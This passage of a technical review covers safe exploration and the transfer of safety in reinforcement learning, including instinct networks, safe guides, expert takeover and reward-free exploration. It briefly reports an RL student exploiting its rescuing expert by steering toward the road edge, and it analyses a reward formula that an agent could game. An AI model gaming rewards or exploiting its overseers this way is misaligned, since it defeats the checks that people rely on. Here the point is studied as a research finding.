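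PPO with a Lagrangian penalty was safer than the prior in Safety Gym, but unlike the prior, it had access to the costs. Three trials are too few to say much about the size of the difference. Even so, the result gives no reason to prefer the prior when a cost signal is available. The prior would be useful where solved tasks already exist and nobody recorded the costs.

### Changed maps

The tests so far kept the environment the same and moved the goal. Karimpanal and colleagues also changed the map. In three versions of the grid they added or removed obstacles, and in a fourth they shifted most of them two cells up and two to the right. On each map they trained a new prior twice, once starting from the old prior and once from scratch.

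They measured the temporal-difference error, the gap between the prior's current value for an action and the value that the latest experience implies. Starting from the old prior gave a much lower error at first on the three maps with added or removed obstacles, but a slightly higher one on the shifted map. They conclude that the prior transfers to some extent, but not in general.

A rough count shows why shifting walls is worse than removing some of them. Suppose 100 moves on the original map lead into a wall. If the new map removes the walls behind 10 of them, the old prior is wrong about those 10, while a blank prior is wrong about the other 90. If every wall shifts instead, the old prior is wrong about 200 moves: the 100 that used to cause a collision and the 100 that now do. A blank prior is wrong only about the 100 that now do.

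The error measures how much the prior still has to learn, and the experiment did not count collisions. If the prior still flags a wall that has been removed, the agent takes a detour, but if it fails to flag a new wall, the agent drives into it. Both mistakes add the same amount to the error. An old prior could therefore have the same error on a map with 10 fewer obstacles as on one with 10 more, although only the added obstacles would damage the robot.

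The theorem suggests that the shifted map could be dangerous as well as slow to learn. Beside a wall that has moved, the prior may rule out the only safe moves and allow the collision, in which case it does worse than random exploration. The pseudo-rewards come from solved tasks, so correcting the prior requires Q-functions for tasks on the new map. The agent may have to hit the new walls to learn those Q-functions.

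### Shared constraints from expert demonstrations

Later researchers have looked for the common factor in expert demonstrations instead of Q-functions. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) assume that if an expert passes up an action that would have earned more reward, the action is probably forbidden. Their algorithm repeatedly trains a policy for each task to maximise reward under the current estimate of the constraint, then updates the constraint to penalise what those policies do but the experts do not.

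A constraint learned from a single task tends to forbid everything the expert did not happen to do. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls but received a penalty of 1 for every step it spent doing so. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then taking the average or the maximum also failed. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together roughly recovered the real walls.

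The failure of averaging suggests that other methods that combine tasks only after learning them separately, as the prior does, may also fail. But it isn't direct evidence against the prior, because an expert's demonstrations contain no information about what would happen if the agent drove into a wall, whereas a Q-function includes a value for doing so.

Kim and colleagues assume that the reward for each task is known and that the experts are safe. In their experiments, the experts were policies trained with the true constraint, so a cost signal was already available. Recovering a constraint exactly can take as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 2,016 for a 21-by-24 grid with four actions. Kim and colleagues also prove a more practical result, that a constraint learned from enough randomly drawn tasks will keep new tasks of the same kind approximately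 safe on average.

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that the rewards are known. Their algorithm receives a mixture of routes from experts with different preferences, without being told which expert produced which route. It sorts the routes into groups, estimates what each group prefers, and looks for cells that all the groups avoid. They tested it on a 6-by-6 grid with water that neither expert could enter, using 10 routes from an expert that liked grass and 10 from one that liked rocks.

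The algorithm correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary cells that neither expert had visited. This happened because it forbids an unvisited cell if doing so makes the observed routes sufficiently more probable, and ruling out alternatives always makes the remaining routes more probable. For example, if there are 10 equally attractive routes and two of them cross a cell that no expert entered, forbidding that cell raises the probability of each of the other eight from 1 in 10 to 1 in 8, whether or not the cell contains water.

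## A fixed protective network that corrects a new learner

The prior in the previous section can reject a bad action, but the agent then has to draw another one at random. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, added a second network that supplies a replacement. They call it an instinct because it stays fixed while the agent learns, like the inborn fears that protect young animals. An ordinary policy network learns the new task, and the instinct corrects its actions near hazards. The instinct can also mix its own action with the policy's, unlike a recovery policy, which takes full control.

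### Instincts found by evolution

The 2020 version uses meta-learning, which means training a system to learn new tasks quickly. In an outer loop, a genetic algorithm keeps a population of 480 candidates, each with its own instinct, starting policy weights and learning rate. In an inner loop, each candidate learns four tasks in turn. For each task, it collects 2,000 steps of experience, updates the policy once with PPO and makes a test run. Its score is the reward from the test run minus a penalty for every violation during practice.

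The policy goes back to its starting weights after each task, and the instinct does not change within a candidate's lifetime. The best 10% of candidates become the parents of the next generation, which inherits their weights with small random changes. Each generation takes 480 × 4 × 2,000 = 3.84 million practice steps.

The test used a small flat map with four hazard zones. The agent started in the centre and had 20 steps to reach one of four goals. It had sensors for the hazards but none for the goal, so it had to work out where to go from its reward, the negative of its distance to the goal. Each step in a hazard zone lowered the reward by another 10. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions, with the distance score measured after one policy update.

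| Agent | Distance score (higher is better) | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Evolved policy, no instinct in evolution | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Evolved policy, instinct removed afterwards | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Random policy with the evolved instinct | −13.7 | 33.4 |
| Random policy alone | −13.3 | 75.9 |

An agent that never left the centre would score about −12.7, so the policy that evolved without an instinct, though very safe, did little better on average than standing still. Only the combination was both safe and good at reaching the goals.

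In the fourth row, which is the most relevant to transfer, the evolved instinct prevented just over half of the violations when paired with a random policy. It had evolved alongside one policy and did not receive the proposed action as an input, so its corrections could only suit that policy's usual behavior.

PPO updated the policy using the probability of the action the policy proposed, not that of the mixed action the agent carried out. Like the relabelling in Recovery RL, this treats the correction as part of the environment, and avoids the bias that overrides can introduce into on-policy learning. But the policy may never learn to be safe by itself. Removing the instinct raised violations from 0.05 to 8.6, so the instinct must stay in place after training.

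### A cheaper version trained on one task

Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, dropped the evolutionary loop. Their new method, instinct-regulated reinforcement learning, prepares the instinct on a single source task in two phases:

1. A helper policy learns to reach a goal on a map without hazards.
2. The researchers add hazards and freeze the helper policy. The instinct then learns, with PPO, to correct it.

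The helper policy has never encountered hazards, so it drives straight through them, which gives the instinct many collisions to learn from. After the second phase, the researchers discard the helper, freeze the instinct and attach it to a new, random policy on the target task.

The instinct now receives the proposed action as well as the sensor readings, since a new policy might propose anything. It outputs an action of its own and a mixing value m between 0 and 1. The robot carries out

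$$a^F = m\,a^P + (1-m)\,a^I$$

where a^P is the policy's proposal and a^I is the instinct's action. At m = 1 the policy has full control, and at m = 0 the instinct does.

Each action has two numbers, one for driving and one for turning. Suppose the floor-crossing robot is close to a hazard and its policy proposes (0.08, 0), which means driving straight forward. The instinct outputs (−0.05, 0.10), which means reversing while turning right, and sets m to 0.2. The driving command is then 0.2 × 0.08 + 0.8 × (−0.05) = −0.024, and the turning command is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08, so the robot backs away slowly while turning right. Further from the hazard, with m at 0.9, the same two actions would give (0.067, 0.01), and the robot would drive forward almost as the policy proposed.

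A mixture of two safe actions can be unsafe. If the policy steers left around an obstacle, the instinct steers right, and m is 0.5, the turns cancel and the robot drives straight into the obstacle. The instinct can learn to avoid such cases because it receives the policy's proposed action, but the formula doesn't rule them out.

### A reward that can change sign

If the instinct's only aim were to avoid hazards, it could succeed by stopping the robot altogether. Its training reward therefore also depends on progress:

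$$r^I = (1-hH)\,m\,r_t\,D$$

Here h is 1 if the robot is in a hazard and 0 otherwise, and r_t is how much closer the robot came to the goal in that step. H sets the penalty for collisions, and D scales the whole reward. After a search, Grbic and Risi chose H = 100 and D = 15. The table gives the reward for a step of 0.01 metres.

| Step | Reward at m = 0.9 | Reward at m = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, towards the goal | 0.135 | 0.03 |
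| Safe, away from the goal | −0.135 | −0.03 |
| In a hazard, towards the goal | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| In a hazard, away from the goal | +13.4 | +3.0 |

The instinct learns not to intervene when the robot is safe because the first row gives it more reward when m is high. The third row gives it a strong incentive to avoid collisions on the way to the goal.

The last row looks like a mistake. Grbic and Risi write that a collision makes the reward negative whenever H is greater than 1, but that is true only if the robot is approaching the goal. If it is moving away, r_t is also negative, so the instinct receives a positive reward, 99 times what it would receive for a safe step of the same length towards the goal.

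In principle, an instinct could exploit this by entering a hazard with a low m and backing out with a higher one. Ten steps in at m = 0.2 would lose about 30 in reward, and ten steps back at m = 0.5 would gain about 74. The net gain of 44 is slightly more than the 40.5 for driving three metres safely towards the goal at m = 0.9. A second loophole is that a collision at m = 0 carries no penalty, because m multiplies the whole reward.

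The error probably did less harm than these figures suggest. The helper policy was good at reaching the goal, so most of its collisions would have happened on the way there, when the penalty has the right sign, and the trained instinct did avoid hazards. The released code may also compute the reward differently from the paper. The formula is unchanged in a later version of the text, which appears in *Super Turing Evolving Lifelong Learning ARchitecture (STELLAR)* (Pilly, 2022), the final report of the US defence research project that funded the work. Subtracting a fixed amount for each step in a hazard would remove both loopholes, and the researchers did this in the reward for the target tasks.

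### From reaching goals to pressing buttons and pushing boxes

The source task was a version of Safety Gym's Goal task with 24 hazards in a dense grid. The target tasks were Buttons, with eight hazards in random positions, and Push, in which the robot had to cross a grid of 20 hazards before it could push a box to its target. Grbic and Risi kept the box and its target clear of the hazards because pushing a box around them was extremely difficult to learn. They also gave goals and buttons separate lidar channels, because with Safety Gym's shared channel, a policy trained to drive to the goal could have pressed the buttons without learning anything new.

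The researchers compared the instinct with two baselines that had no instinct. One started from a random policy and learned each target task from scratch, and the other had already trained on the Goal task with hazards. All three learned from the same reward, which included a collision penalty that the researchers had tuned to suit the baselines.

On Buttons, the median over 10 runs was 608 collisions with the instinct, counting each step in a hazard as one collision. Training lasted 300 epochs of 215 episodes, so this is about one collision every 106 episodes. The baselines had far more, but their results appear only as box plots, on a scale that runs to 60,000 collisions for Buttons and 300,000 for Push. On Push, the instinct prevented almost all collisions, while both baselines had large spikes in collisions early in training.

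With the instinct, the robot earned a slightly lower task reward on Buttons, where it moved more cautiously. It may sometimes have stopped completely when hazards blocked the way to the correct button. On Push, the median reward was similar for all three agents.

The pre-trained policy also kept some of its hazard avoidance and collided less on both tasks than the policy trained from scratch. Practising among hazards therefore explains part of the benefit. But the pre-trained policy had to keep changing to learn the new task, and its exploratory noise could still push the robot into a hazard. The instinct stayed fixed and could correct the noisy action before the robot carried it out.

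These baselines are weak because neither used a safety method beyond a fixed penalty. Grbic and Risi also cite Safety Gym's published benchmark, in which constrained agents averaged 25 collisions per episode, but that figure was the benchmark's cost limit. A direct comparison with a safety critic or a recovery policy would have been more informative.

### Conditions for transfer

The method assumes that hazards produce the same sensor readings in every task. This held in these tests because the hazard lidar worked the same way throughout and the hazards were always stationary circles. The tasks also used the same robot, Safety Gym's simple Point. The instinct was therefore not trained on moving obstacles or on a robot that takes longer to stop.

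Because the instinct is fixed, the agent retains what it learned about hazards on the source task but cannot correct the instinct's mistakes. If the instinct misjudges a certain arrangement of hazards, it will repeat the error every time the robot encounters that arrangement.

The totals also leave out collisions during pre-training, which the researchers deliberately made frequent. The second phase lasted about 64,500 episodes, as long as training on a target task. In Safety Gym's benchmark, unconstrained agents on the button task averaged 200 collisions per episode. At that rate, 300 episodes would produce 60,000 collisions, though the rate on the Goal map may have differed. As with SafeExplorer's recovery policies, pre-training should be done in a simulator, but here one instinct protected learners on two tasks.

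### In a driving simulator

Grbic and Risi planned to test the instinct next in CARLA, a driving simulator. The test took place as part of STELLAR, a system built at HRL Laboratories that combined 11 components for learning a series of tasks. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023) lists the instinct and a reflex module as two components that provide protection while the system learns new tasks.

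When the reflex module predicts an emergency, it searches for a short sequence of actions that would avoid it, testing candidates in a predictive model, rather than applying a fixed correction. Pilly reports 25% fewer deaths during early training in the Atari game Space Invaders and 41% fewer in River Raid, also an Atari game. These results come from only three runs per game, and Pilly used a second copy of the game as the predictive model, so the predictions were perfect.

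For CARLA, the team trained the instinct with an agent that drove aggressively, again to produce many collisions. The full system then learned to drive a car or a motorcycle among 20 other vehicles, in sun and rain and at different times of day. Some tasks required driving in the correct lane, and others in the opposite lane.

The evaluation did not show whether the instinct made driving safer. The published measures cover how quickly the system learned, how well it remembered old tasks and how much reward it earned. Collisions lowered the reward and ended the episode, but there is no separate count of them. In one series of tasks, the system's performance relative to agents trained on a single task rose from 0.97 to 1.74 after the team added the instinct together with two other components. In later experiments, the team removed components one by one to measure their effects, but did not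 test the instinct this way. They left it out of the final evaluation, in MiniGrid, because the participating teams had agreed not to train anything in advance.

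## A guide that learns to explore safely before the task is known

The safe guide, which Yang and colleagues presented at the AI conference ECAI in 2023, is a complete policy that can drive the robot by itself. It learns to move around safely in a simulator or laboratory before anyone has chosen a task. Once there is a task, a second policy, called the student, learns it with the guide's help. The student eventually acts without the guide, whereas an instinct network has to stay attached to the agent after training.

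### Rewarding movement and randomness

On the source task, the guide receives costs but no task reward. Yang and colleagues reward it for the distance it moves in each step and add a bonus for keeping its actions random, because a guide trained only to avoid costs could stand still, which would not help a student that has to find a goal. A Lagrangian penalty keeps the guide's expected cost below a limit.

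Random movement alone explores poorly because the steps tend to cancel out. A robot that takes 100 one-centimetre steps in random directions typically ends up only about 10 centimetres from where it started. In a comparison, a guide without the distance reward was safe but covered a smaller area. However, a robot earns as much distance reward for driving in circles as for crossing the room at the same speed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the distance reward does not explicitly reward exploration, but found that it worked well in practice.

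### The student's objective

The student maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_t+\omega\log\pi^{G}(a_t\mid\Xi(s_t))-(\alpha+\omega)\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)\Big]$$

while a Lagrangian penalty again limits its cost. Here π is the student, π^G is the guide and r is the task reward. The mapping Ξ removes the goal readings from the student's observations, because the guide never learned to use them. α sets the bonus for randomness and ω sets the strength of imitation.

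The two terms with ω combine into ω log(π^G/π), which rewards the student for actions that the guide is more likely to choose than the student is. Suppose that near a hazard, the guide turns right with probability 0.6 and drives forward with probability 0.05, while the student does each with probability 0.3. With ω = 1, the student gains 0.69 for turning right and loses 1.79 for driving forward. With ω = 0.1, it gains 0.07 and loses 0.18, so the task reward can easily outweigh these amounts.

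Yang and colleagues set ω equal to the Lagrange multiplier of the student's cost limit. While the student is unsafe, it therefore imitates the guide more strongly, and ω needs no preset schedule. But because the multiplier reacts late, imitation gives little protection in the first few episodes.

### Two rules for sharing control

The guide can also control the robot directly while the student is learning. Yang and colleagues tested two rules for deciding which of them acts:

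- **Control-switch:** The student starts every episode. After the first step with a cost, the guide takes over until the episode ends.
- **Linear-decay:** The guide starts with full control, and its probability of acting falls by a fixed amount after each round of training, however safe the student is.

Under both rules, some of the student's training data comes from actions the guide chose. Importance sampling can correct for this, and because the guide's actions are random, the ratio of probabilities is well defined, unlike with a deterministic recovery policy. Each sample gets the weight

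$$I(s,a)=\min\Big(\max\Big(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi^{b}(a\mid s)},\,0.1\Big),\,2\Big)$$

where π^b is the policy that chose the action. The student's own actions have a weight of 1. If the guide turned right with probability 0.6 and the student would have done so with probability 0.3, the sample counts half. If the student's probability were 0.03, the ratio would be 0.05, which the formula raises to 0.1.

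Without the upper limit, a few samples with very large ratios could dominate an update, but clipping makes the correction inexact. Under control-switch, the algorithm also stores the two policies' data separately and draws three quarters of each training batch from the student's own experience.

### Why a safe guide should stay safe

Yang and colleagues prove that a policy which meets the cost limit on the source task will also meet the target task's limit, under three assumptions:

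1. Both tasks have the same actions.
2. The cost limit on the target task is at least as high as on the source task.
3. The mapping preserves future cost. If two target states look the same to the guide, each action must lead to the same expected future cost in both.

The proof uses an imagined agent that spends its first few steps in the source task and the rest in the target task. Each source state stands for a group of target states, and its cost and transitions are averages over that group. By the third assumption, every state in the group has the same expected future cost, so averaging over them doesn't change that cost. The expected cost therefore stays the same as source steps are added one at a time, and a policy has the same expected cost in both tasks. If the guide's expected cost is 4 in the source task, where the limit is 5, it is also 4 in the target task, where the limit might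 be 8.

The third assumption fails if the mapping leaves out information that affects safety. Suppose the target task is to carry heavy parcels, but the guide was trained only on an empty robot and does not receive the load sensor's reading. The robot needs 0.3 metres to stop when empty and 0.6 when loaded. Half a metre from a hazard, the guide receives the same input in both cases, but braking there is safe only if the robot is empty. Worn tyres, or anything else that changes how the robot moves, can cause the same problem.

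As written, the assumption is also too strict for the researchers' own experiments. It covers every policy on the target task, including one that drives straight to its goal. That policy's expected cost depends on whether a hazard is in the way, but the guide does not observe the goal, so it cannot tell the two cases apart. The proof still holds for the guide because it only requires the assumption for policies that ignore the goal.

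However, the theorem does not cover the student or the two policies together. Under control-switch, the cost of an episode is the cost of the student's first violation plus any cost the guide adds afterwards. Yang and colleagues argue that the guide can basically keep the expected cost within the limit even from an unsafe state. This is plausible if the guide met similar states in training, but less so if the student hands over control at full speed in the middle of a hazard.

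### Results in three environments

The tests used three navigation environments in Safety Gym, with 10 seeds each. In all of them, the student had to reach a goal.

| Environment | Robot | Obstacles | What changes between episodes | Cost limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Point | 1 hazard | Only the robot's starting position | 5 |
| Semi-dynamic | Car | 4 hazards, 4 vases | Also the goal | 8 |
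| Dynamic | Point | 8 hazards, 1 vase | Also the obstacles | 25 |

The safe guide with control-switch kept the average cost within the limit throughout training in all three environments, and thus achieved the largest possible safety jump-start. The only other method that always stayed within the limit was EGPO, a baseline with an expert that already knew the target task. Linear-decay exceeded the limit in the two harder environments, perhaps because it gave the student control on a fixed schedule, whether or not the student was ready.

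CPO and SAC with a Lagrangian penalty, both trained from scratch, exceeded the limit early in training. They eventually became safe in the first two environments but not in the dynamic one. Yang and colleagues also pre-trained both algorithms with the guide's distance reward and then continued training them on the target task. This did not ensure safety and sometimes made the results worse, although it greatly improved CPO in the static environment. Yang and colleagues suspect that a policy trained for one reward struggles to adapt to another. In Grbic and Risi's tests, by contrast, a pre-trained policy kept some of its hazard avoidance.

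Yang and colleagues then varied parts of the method in the static environment.

| Change to the method | Safety during training | Effect on the student |
|---|---|---|
| No distance reward for the guide | Still safe | Needed more experience to perform well |
| Fixed or steadily falling imitation strength | Little difference | Improved more slowly |
| Only the guide acts | Still safe | Did not find a safe, high-reward policy |
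| Only the student acts | Over the limit early in training | Ended up about as good, and safe |

The guide therefore protected the early episodes by controlling the robot, since imitation alone did not protect them. But the student also had to try its own actions to learn the task well. These comparisons come from the easiest environment, which has a single hazard, so the balance between the guide's control and the student's own actions could be different in other environments.

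### An expert that knows the task

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, introduced EGPO for a driving simulator. An expert policy watches the student and takes over when it would have been very unlikely to choose the student's action itself. Peng and colleagues prove that the expected discounted number of failures during training is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\Big)$$

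where ε is the expert's maximum probability of an unsafe action per step and η is the probability below which it takes over. K measures how wide a range of actions the expert accepts. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001, η = 0.05 and K = 1, the bound is 12, compared with 0.1 for the expert alone. The guarantee is therefore loose, but it does depend on the quality of the expert. In the experiments, the cost during training was almost zero with a good expert and higher with weaker ones.

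The student can also exploit the expert. When Peng and colleagues removed the penalty for interventions, the student learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road. The expert rescued it every time and earned the reward on its behalf. In tests without the expert, the student never reached its destination.

For their comparison, Yang and colleagues changed EGPO so that the expert took over after the first unsafe action and the cost limit replaced the penalty for interventions. This version was safe and earned a high reward with the expert available, but its student did not become safe on its own. The student trained with the safe guide and control-switch became safe on its own in all three environments. Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to the student's imitation of the guide. Removing the intervention penalty from EGPO may also have contributed, given the results of the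 driving tests.

### What counts as safe

The cost limit applies to the expected cost per episode, so in the dynamic environment an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode counted as safe. Under control-switch, the guide takes over only after the student's first violation, so with a limit of zero the method would fail as soon as the student made a mistake. It suits hazards that do little damage on first contact, unlike a staircase. An earlier workshop paper, *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022), described the result more cautiously, as preventing violations "almost completely".

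The results also exclude the guide's own violations during training. Yang and colleagues argue that a guide can serve many target tasks, so its training becomes a small part of the total. This is reasonable in principle, but the task in all three environments was to reach a goal. The experiments did not test whether the same guide could help a student learn a different task, such as pushing a box.

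### A teacher that adjusts when it steps in

*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) applied a similar design to changing lanes on a simulated motorway. Qisong Yang, who was first author on the safe-guide study, is a co-author. The guide, here called the teacher, again learns from costs and a reward for movement. The student imitates the teacher more strongly when the safety multiplier is high.

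The cost is graded and starts to rise when the gap to another vehicle is less than 1.2 seconds of driving. At 20 metres per second, that is 24 metres, so a gap of 18 metres has a cost of 0.25. The teacher takes over for the rest of the episode once the cost exceeds a threshold τ, which changes after each epoch e:

$$\tau_{e+1}=\operatorname{clip}\big(\tau_e+0.5\,(r^*-\hat r_e),\,0,\,\tau_{\max}\big)$$

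Here r̂ is the share of recent steps that the teacher controlled, and r* is a reference share. Of the four values of r* tested, 5% gave the highest reward. With that value, if the teacher has controlled 15% of recent steps, the threshold falls by 0.05, so the teacher steps in sooner. If it has controlled 1%, the threshold rises by 0.02 and the student gets more freedom.

This rule can reinforce itself, because a higher threshold leads to fewer interventions even if the student drives as before, and fewer interventions raise the threshold again. The rate of intervention is therefore an imperfect measure of safety, and only the maximum threshold stops the teacher from becoming steadily more lenient.

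The table shows the share of test episodes after training that ended in a crash. The last column uses recorded traffic from a US highway.

| Method | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Heavy traffic | Recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive teacher | 1% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| EGPO | 1% | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| Teacher's policy, trained further | 2% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| PPO with Lagrangian penalty | 5% | 5% | 6% | 15% |
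| SAC with Lagrangian penalty | 6% | 8% | 9% | 39% |

The adaptive teacher gave the best results overall, but its advantage was small when the other cars replayed recorded movements and could not react to the student. In medium traffic, the trained student crashed as rarely as the teacher did by itself but drove faster, at 21.8 metres per second instead of 18.8, so it had learned more than just the teacher's caution.

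Replacing the adaptive intervention rule with a fixed one raised the crash rate in medium traffic from 1% to 6%. When Huang and colleagues also removed the imitation and the weighting of the teacher's data, the rate reached 39%, far higher than for PPO without a teacher. A teacher can evidently do harm if the student does not learn properly from its interventions. The researchers prove a bound on how far the combined policy's reward can differ from the teacher's, but do not guarantee that the policy's cost stays within the limit.

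### Taking over before the limit is reached

Instead of waiting for a violation, an agent can hand over control when it predicts that it might exceed its cost limit. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, do this with an algorithm called SOOPER. It starts with a cautious policy that is already safe, and this policy takes over at step t if

$$c_{<t}+\gamma^t\,Q_c(s_t,a_t)\ge d$$

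where c_{<t} is the discounted cost so far in the episode. Q_c is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the agent takes the proposed action and the cautious policy acts from then on. Suppose the limit d is 25, the robot has already incurred a cost of 6, and discounting is negligible. An action with an estimated future cost of 15 is allowed, because the total is 21. An action with an estimate of 20 would bring the total to 26, so the cautious policy takes over first.

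The algorithm makes its cost estimate pessimistic by using several neural networks to predict what each action will do and adding to the cost wherever they disagree. The cautious policy intervenes less as the predictions improve. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode if the starting policy is safe and the margins of error on the predictions are correct. Neural networks provide only approximate margins, but SOOPER stayed within the limit in all the simulated tasks, with five seeds each. On a real remote-controlled race car, it roughly doubled the reward of the starting policy and also stayed within the limit.

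Wendl and colleagues argue that a separate phase of reward-free exploration wastes time on a policy unrelated to the task, and that the agent may perform arbitrarily badly until the phase ends. This objection is weaker when the exploration takes place in a simulator, as it can with the safe guide. SOOPER also needs preparation, because its starting policy must come from a simulator or recorded data. In the experiments, that policy was specific to the task, whereas the safe guide can be trained before the task is known.

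### Can reward-free exploration itself be safe?

Reward-free exploration is useful because the same data can be used for many tasks. Miryoosefi and Jin's *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses such data to solve problems with constraints, but does not guarantee safety while the agent collects it. Huang, Yang and Liang's *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (2022) adds that guarantee with an algorithm called SWEET.

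SWEET needs a baseline policy whose expected cost is known to be below the limit. Without one, an agent that knows nothing about its environment cannot be sure that even its first action is safe. Similarly, in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), an agent that knows a strictly safe policy can avoid violations with high probability, while one that knows only that such a policy exists can at best keep its violations bounded.

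SWEET explores as follows:

1. It runs the baseline policy and uses the data to estimate how the environment responds to each action.
2. It calculates an expected cost and a margin of error for each policy. It keeps using the baseline until the baseline's cost plus its margin is comfortably below the limit.
3. It then considers every policy whose cost plus margin is within the limit, and runs the one with the largest margin, because that policy has the most to reveal.
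4. It stops when the largest margin is small enough.

Suppose the limit is 0.3, where 1 is the highest possible cost of an episode. A policy with an estimated cost of 0.15 and a margin of 0.1 is allowed, but another with the same estimate and a margin of 0.2 is not allowed until more data reduces the margin. After exploring, the agent can compute a near-optimal policy for any reward, and even for a new cost limit, without collecting more data.

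The title's claim of "nearly no additional" data refers to how the requirement grows with the size of the problem. For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the best earlier method without safety constraints needed on the order of HS²A/ε² episodes, where ε is the permitted shortfall in reward. If only the exploration has to be safe, SWEET needs on the order of

$$\frac{HS^2A}{\Delta^2}\Big(\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}+\frac{1}{\kappa^2}\Big)$$

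where Δ is the gap between the limit and the lowest achievable cost, and κ is how far the baseline is known to be below the limit. The dependence on H, S and A is the same, but the other factors can be large. With ε and κ at 0.1 and Δ at 0.2, the second expression is 50 times the first.

SWEET's guarantee covers only the expected cost of each policy it runs. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) extends reward-free exploration to constraints on individual steps, but aims to keep violations small rather than eliminate them. SWEET's proofs also assume an environment with a finite number of states or a particular mathematical structure, so they don't cover a neural network steering a robot by lidar. For such a robot, a guide trained in a simulator could serve as the baseline policy if it stays safe outside the simulator.

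## Keeping safe behaviour when the environment changes

The safe guide's theorem holds only if the target environment preserves the future cost of each action, and a newly polished floor can break that condition. Suppose the floor-crossing robot trains in a simulator where it drives at 1 metre per second and full braking slows it by 2 metres per second every second. It needs 0.25 metres to stop, so it learns to brake 0.3 metres from a hazard. If the real floor gives half the grip, the robot needs 0.5 metres and slides 0.2 metres into the hazard, even though its goal, sensors and policy haven't changed.

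A robot may still reach its goal while behaving unsafely, so a test of task success could miss the problem. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot manipulation, warns that after transfer a robot can keep placing objects accurately while exceeding its force limits, or while its safety mechanism intervenes too late.

### Disturbing the guide's actions

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, adapted the safe guide to cope with such changes without knowing in advance which ones will occur. While the guide practises on the source task, the algorithm mixes a disturbance into its actions:

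$$a=(1-w)\,a^{G}+w\,n$$

Here a^G is the guide's action, n is the disturbance and w sets the disturbance's strength, from 0.06 to 0.35. In one version, n is random noise. In another, it comes from an adversary, a second policy that learns to maximise cost. A third version adds no disturbance and instead gives the guide a bonus for randomness.

The adversary's disturbance helps because weaker grip and a weaker braking command have similar effects. Suppose −1 is full braking, +1 is full acceleration and the adversary's weight, w, is 0.29. If the guide brakes fully while the adversary accelerates fully, the robot carries out 0.71 × (−1) + 0.29 × 1 = −0.42. It then needs about 0.6 metres to stop, so a guide that stays safe with this disturbance brakes early enough for a floor with half the grip. But the disturbance cannot reproduce every change. For example, no combination of throttle and steering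 commands would push the robot sideways, as a sloping floor might.

Zubia and colleagues prove that if the guide is safe on the source task under every change in the physics up to a certain size, it is also safe under any physics the target task might have. They keep the assumptions made for the safe guide about actions, cost limits and the removal of the goal readings, and also assume that the possible versions of the target physics differ by a bounded amount.

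Unlike the original theorem, this one allows the physics to change, but it gives little practical help. The proof sets the "certain size" to the largest difference between the source physics and any possible target physics, so in effect it shows only that a guide that is safe across a range of physics is safe in any target within that range. The theorem doesn't specify how wide the range is, or whether any useful policy is safe throughout it. No general formula gives the range that a given w covers, so the researchers measured it.

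### Costs after the physics changed

Zubia and colleagues tested Safety-Gymnasium's Point robot in three environments, varying its mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times their original values in 64 combinations. The table shows the cost of guides trained with random noise when they acted alone. The first number is the cost under the worst combination, and the number in brackets is the average over all 64.

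| Noise weight w | 1 hazard (limit 5) | 5 hazards (limit 8) | 8 hazards, 8 vases (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805 (317) | 863 (269) | 537 (89) |
| 0.12 | 874 (438) | 843 (179) | 90 (34) |
| 0.23 | 2.3 (0.2) | 91 (22) | 286 (127) |
| 0.29 | 3.2 (0.1) | 96 (18) | 859 (168) |

Noise could make a very large difference, but only two guides stayed within the limit under the worst combination, both in the easiest environment. In the other two environments, no guide stayed within the limit even on average, whichever kind of disturbance it had trained with. The adversary's best worst-case cost in the one-hazard environment was 38.5.

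The results come from one batch of guides, and the researchers warn against using them to compare noise weights. Chance or small differences in settings may have a large effect. For example, in the one-hazard environment, a guide from the randomness-bonus series with the bonus set to zero had a worst-case cost of 147, compared with 805 for the undisturbed guide in the table.

A guide that was robust by itself did not always lower its student's initial cost. For students that learned with SAC, nearly all guides lowered the first-epoch cost on average compared with learning from scratch, but every guide raised it under at least one combination of mass and friction. The guide with w = 0.29 in the one-hazard environment had a worst-case cost of only 3.2 by itself, yet its student's initial cost was up to 195% higher than without a guide. This may be because a very cautious guide stops moving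 when it takes over, which adds to the cost at every step if the student has already entered a hazard. Nearly all students that learned with DDPG, whose policy is deterministic apart from added noise, started with a lower cost than without a guide, even under the worst combination.

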